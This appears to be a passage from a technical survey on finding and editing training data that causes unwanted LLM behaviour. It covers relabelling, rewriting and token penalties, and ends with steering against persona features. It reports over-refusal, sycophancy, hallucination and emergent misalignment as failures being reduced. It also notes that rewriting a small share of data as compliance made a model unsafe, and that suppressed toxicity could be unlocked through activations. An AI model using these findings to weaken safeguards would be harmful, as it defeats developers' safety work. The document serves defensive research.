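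In one transcript, the idea that the user's first language was really Russian appeared repeatedly in the paragraphs. It appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only plausible hint, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Five transcripts, each with a different language, showed the same pattern: references to the target language appeared well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

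This suggested that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such data would have taught the model to look for subtle signs of a user's native language. The team searched the fine-tuning data and found examples of this mistake.

People formed a hypothesis from the internal reading and worked out what sort of data would explain it, without using an influence score or ranking. A script that compares the language of each prompt with the language of its response would have found the faulty examples in minutes, but nobody had a reason to write one. In Anthropic's cases of test awareness and Jones Foods, staff also started with a clue about where to look.

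The autoencoder's paragraphs often contain false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, notes that a second method backed up the findings in every case study. Here the second method was inspecting the training data, which gives good evidence for the diagnosis because the hypothesis was so specific. A retraining test would be stronger evidence, but the account does not compare a model trained with the malformed pairs to one trained without them.

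### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, training updates the model using the reward for each answer, and the updated model writes new answers. Deleting one answer changes the model slightly, which changes every answer it writes afterwards. Most of the examples behind a late behaviour would therefore not exist if the early ones had been different. Retraining without an example could mean reusing the original later answers or letting the model write new ones, and the two can produce quite different models.

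One way around this is to attribute only a single update. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* does so before each update, while the answers are still in a buffer of 512:

1. Compute the average loss gradient on a set of reference solutions.
2. Compute the training gradient for each answer in the buffer, using its reward.
3. Take the dot product of the two, and discard the answer if it is negative.
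4. Update the model on the rest, giving more weight to answers with higher scores.

The filter acts on an answer before the model learns from it, so no retraining is needed to undo a mistake. On reasoning tasks with five small models, it significantly outperformed the comparison methods in 36 of 45 settings. It also did better than discarding answers at random. Among answers with the correct result, those with negative scores were more often based on flawed reasoning. A developer could presumably replace the reference gradient with the gradient of a harmful feature's activation, then discard answers that would strengthen that feature. The study did not test this. Its scores also predict only the effect of the next training step, so many individually harmless updates could still add up to a harmful trait.

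For debugging after training, the prompts, environments and reward rule are better targets than the model's individual answers. They stay the same when the model is trained again, so removing one is a well-defined experiment. If an environment rewards cheating, deleting the transcripts of cheating will not help for long, because the next run will produce more.

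## Relabelling, rewriting or suppressing examples instead of deleting them

Deleting a training example doesn't add an example of the behaviour you want. If the remaining data demonstrates the unwanted behaviour, the model still learns it. Suppose 1,000 examples train a model to bluff when it doesn't know an answer, and 600 train it to admit ignorance. Deleting 300 of the bluffing examples leaves 700, still more than the 600 that admit ignorance. Rewriting those 300 to admit ignorance also leaves 700 bluffing examples, but raises the number that admit ignorance to 900.

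The influence formula also favours replacement. To first order, replacing the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with $y'$ changes $f$ by

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(x,y') - \mathcal{I}_f(x,y)}{N}.$$

Deleting an example only removes the old response's contribution to $f$, while rewriting it also adds the new response's contribution. If the old response scores 0.1 and the new one scores −2, deletion lowers $f$ by $0.1/N$ and rewriting lowers it by $2.1/N$. This is probably why swapping the labels of OLMo 2's preference pairs worked better than deleting the pairs.

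### The same examples deleted, doubled and rewritten

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these edits directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. Their $f$ was the average log-probability of 300 abstaining responses. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 of OLMo 2's SFT examples and took 1,600 (2.5%) from each end of the ranking. In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines. In one low-scoring example, the user asks about two obscure pieces of music, and the assistant offers a vague comparison instead of admitting ignorance.

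They edited each set in four ways:

- deleting the examples
- giving them double weight
- replacing each response with one of 80 stock abstentions
- replacing each response with one of 20 stock promises to comply

They then retrained four models, with the data in the same order every time, and repeated the edits on random examples. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and larger weights or larger sets did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting examples moved abstention up or down as intended, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after rewriting with stock abstentions.

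| Model | No edit | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. Where OLMo 2 7B gained most, the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. The models lost little general ability. OLMo 2 1B's score on school maths problems fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples had a similar effect.

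These results show which examples are effective to edit, but they don't establish that those examples caused the original behaviour. If the highest-scoring examples had caused the model's existing abstention, deleting them should have weakened it, but it did not do so reliably. Rewriting also worked at both ends of the ranking, although the examples there supposedly had opposite effects. The scores seem to have found questions on which abstaining is a plausible response. A stock abstention attached to such a question presumably generalises to similar test questions better than one attached to a request for code.

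There may be simpler ways to find those questions. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to recognise unanswerable questions and selected the examples with the highest projections on its direction, much as a vector filter would. Rewriting these examples with promises to comply worked about as well as rewriting the influence-selected ones. Rewriting them with abstentions had little effect, probably because many of the responses already abstained, but a developer could skip the examples that already do. Selecting by influence also produced larger lasting effects than several other selection rules, but they did not include a word search or an LLM judge told to look for bluffing.

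#### The refusal test

The same experiment on safety refusals with OLMo 2 7B gave a similar contrast but had a larger drawback. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test whether a model resists harmful requests, and XSTest mainly tests whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Edit | Examples | WildJailbreak (harmful) | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
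| None | | 79.2% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
| Deletion | Highest-scoring | 78.4% | 82.5% | 47.2% |
| Deletion | Random | 76.3% | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| Rewriting as refusals | Highest-scoring | 88.0% | 85.9% | 25.2% |
| Rewriting as refusals | Random | 79.5% | 84.4% | 50.4% |
| Rewriting as compliance | Highest-scoring | 33.4% | 41.6% | 25.2% |
| Rewriting as compliance | Random | 34.6% | 63.1% | 44.4% |

Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the score on one safety test by nine points and on the other by two, but halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to their broad target, which combined many kinds of refusal. The stock responses may also have contributed, since training on them doesn't teach the model to distinguish one request from another. Writing a response for each prompt could work better.

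The choice of examples hardly mattered on WildJailbreak, where promises to comply did almost as much damage when the examples were chosen at random. Changing 2.5% of the responses was enough to make the model unsafe, which is a good reason to check rewritten data before training on it.

### Suppressing toxic text during training

A developer can also keep harmful text in the data and train the model not to reproduce it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *IF-GUIDE* after finding that deletion worked poorly. To test deletion, they trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored each example by its influence on toxic completions, and retrained without the highest-scoring examples. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

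Harmless words had added noise to the documents' scores, as they do to activation scores, so IF-Guide works on tokens:

1. Average the gradients for a set of toxic completions, and subtract the average for harmless ones.
2. Use the result to compute an influence score for every token in the corpus.
3. Rank documents by how many tokens score above the 99th percentile and by the sum of those scores. Working down the list, select these tokens and one neighbour on each side, up to 2% of the corpus.
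4. Train on everything, but reverse the sign of the loss on the selected tokens $T$:

$$L = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$ after the text before it. With $\lambda = 0$, the model learns nothing from predicting the selected tokens, which is close to deleting them. With $\lambda = 1$, it learns to make them unlikely.

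The table compares versions of Pythia-410M. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. The last column gives accuracy at predicting the final word of a story passage.

| Treatment of the data | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.8 | 47.6% |
| Replace examples that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% | 20.6 | 46.4% |
| Ignore IF-Guide's tokens ($\lambda = 0$) | 26.3% | 20.8 | 48.2% |
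| Penalise IF-Guide's tokens ($\lambda = 1$) | 8.5% | 21.9 | 46.2% |
| Penalise tokens chosen by ordinary influence | 43.4% | 21.0 | 48.1% |
| Penalise text that the classifier flags | 21.1% | 88.4 | 16.9% |

Both which tokens are selected and whether they are penalised matter. Ignoring the tokens IF-Guide selected cut toxicity by more than half without reducing fluency, and penalising them cut it by another two thirds. Penalising the tokens the classifier selected ruined the model, because they included too much ordinary text.

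Perplexity rose more for larger models, from 18.7 to 22.2 for Pythia-1B and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama 3.2 1B. Applying IF-Guide as further training to a finished model raised perplexity by at most 6.5% and still reduced the toxicity rate by a factor of 4 to 11. Training broke down when $\lambda$ was above 1, and the models repeated tokens endlessly. This is probably because $\log p_j$ has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing its loss by making the selected tokens ever less likely.

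The reported reductions depend on which classifier measures toxicity. According to the classifier that also selected the toxic completions in step 1, Pythia-1B's toxicity fell from 59.1% to 6.5%. According to a second classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity, it fell from 56.3% to 23.0%.

As with rewriting, success does not show that the chosen text is the only set that could be responsible. Token sets chosen with different scoring models overlapped by only 45% on average but worked about equally well, so a small model can do the scoring for a larger one.

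Coalson and colleagues also looked for a toxicity direction inside the trained models. Adding it to an ordinary Pythia-1B made completions more toxic. In the IF-Guide version, adding the corresponding direction had no effect, but subtracting it made every completion toxic. They conclude that the model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. If so, the penalty left the model able to produce toxic text, and someone with access to the activations could remove the suppression. The suppression still gave some protection against adversarial prompts, which succeeded 22% of the time on the IF-Guide version of Pythia-410M, compared with about 40% on the ordinary model and one trained with DPO.

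### Leaving the data alone and acting on the feature

When a harmful pattern is spread across the whole dataset, editing a short list of examples won't remove it. The developer can instead intervene on the feature during training. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their persona vectors paper. This method adds the harmful direction to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends.

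Adding the unwanted trait through steering during training can keep the weights from acquiring it. Suppose the training responses fit best when the activation has a projection of 1 on the trait's direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the 1. If steering supplies it instead, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the projection returns to 0 when steering stops. If steering supplies 1.5, training changes the weights to subtract 0.5, and the finished model shows less of the trait than it did originally.

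Chen and Arditi tested the method further in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 recent facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it more willing to invent answers. Steering during training kept hallucination at its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model was equally effective against hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while steering during training did not.

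Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, had less success. They fine-tuned three models on data that made them sycophantic or prone to hallucination in at least 89% of cases. At the highest strength tested, steering during training still left sycophancy between 28% and 76% and hallucination between 70% and 95%. They steered at one layer while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may explain the difference.

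They also measured refusals. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of HarmBench's attacks on Qwen2.5 7B from 72.3% to 4.4%, while steering against sycophancy raised the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only the trait and general knowledge would have missed both shifts. Each result comes from a single run.

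#### Hiding or penalising the feature

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, hides the feature from the model during training. For a direction $v$ of length one, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \langle v,h\rangle v,$$

and the gradients pass through the same projection. The model then has to fit the data without using the feature.

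*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used this kind of projection on Qwen2.5 14B, with a small set of persona directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the model also did not learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. That is fine when the data is bad advice, but the method could also keep a model from learning a skill that the developer wants it to get from the data.

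*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses a similar problem by editing the weight gradients to stop training from linking a concept to the task. Ablating the concept would also remove any legitimate use the task has for it. The gradient approach may be sensitive to the details, because projecting the persona directions out of the weight gradient left misalignment unchanged in the Qwen2.5 14B experiment.

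A penalty is a gentler option. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose SAE features by steering in both directions, then added a term to the training loss for each feature $k$ that had risen with misalignment:

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2.$$

The term is zero unless training pushes the feature's activation $z_k$ above its value in the original model. Across six kinds of bad training data, the term reduced broad misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1%. Misalignment returned when training continued longer, apparently through other features or layers.

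The best test of these methods uses data that teaches a wanted trait along with an unwanted one. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compares them in nine such settings. In one, the model should learn to answer in French from examples that also give dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, steering during training gave a better trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than CAFT did. The paper's own method did better still, though with wide confidence intervals. It trains a separate LoRA adapter to show the unwanted trait, attaches it during fine-tuning and then discards it.

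#### Changing the prompt instead of the response

An instruction can serve the same purpose as the steering vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) keep the bad response but add to the training prompt an instruction to produce it, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. They found no significant effect on two tests of knowledge.

The trait can become conditional instead of disappearing. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate again, including one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character. Samyani and colleagues found in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* that steering during training mostly left less of this conditional behaviour. Their evidence on emergent misalignment is limited because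 they used only eight questions and the rates without intervention were already low, at 1.4% and 2.6%.

### Choosing an edit for a flagged set

| Edit | When it fits | Main evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The bad examples form a distinct set, and little else teaches the same thing | Planted financial advice; refusal in OLMo models | Other data teaches the behaviour anyway |
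| Swap preference labels | The rejected response is clearly the better one | One behaviour in OLMo 2 | Needless refusals, weaker maths |
| Rewrite the response | The prompt is useful, and a good response is easy to specify | Abstention in four models, refusal in one | The model overuses the new response |
| Penalise tokens | Short harmful passages sit inside useful text | Toxicity in models of up to 12 billion parameters | Loss of fluency, unstable training |
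| Add an instruction to the prompt | The response contains something worth learning | Several fine-tuning experiments | The trait returns under certain prompts |
| Act on the feature | The lesson is spread over the data, and the feature has passed steering tests | Emergent misalignment, sycophancy and hallucination in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters | Changes in refusal, loss of wanted skills, return through other features |

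For a few thousand flagged SFT examples, rewriting looks like the best default. It keeps the prompts, and the LLM judge that already reads the examples can draft the new responses. Those drafts may pass the judge's tendencies on to the model, so people should check a sample. Deletion is simpler, and it is enough when the flagged examples come from one bad source. A developer who wants to know whether the examples caused the behaviour should test deletion, because a successful rewrite doesn't show whether they did.

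Rewriting is a poor fit for traits with no obvious correct response. An abstention is easy to write, but it is harder to say what a less politically slanted answer about sorting a list would look like. Luo and colleagues express the same reservation about their method. For such traits, acting on the feature is more promising, although nobody seems to have tried it on the persistent OLMo 3 behaviours.

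Whichever edit the developer chooses, the control should apply the same edit to the same number of random examples or, if the edit targets a feature, to a random direction. For methods that act during training, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring broad misalignment, performance on the narrow task, and learning from harmless data. Developers should also measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests on more than one benchmark, because in each model that Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy, at least two safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions.

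Steering the finished model with the original feature is also a useful test. If a small amount of steering brings the behaviour back as easily as before, the edit has probably weakened the link between the feature and the assistant without removing the feature.
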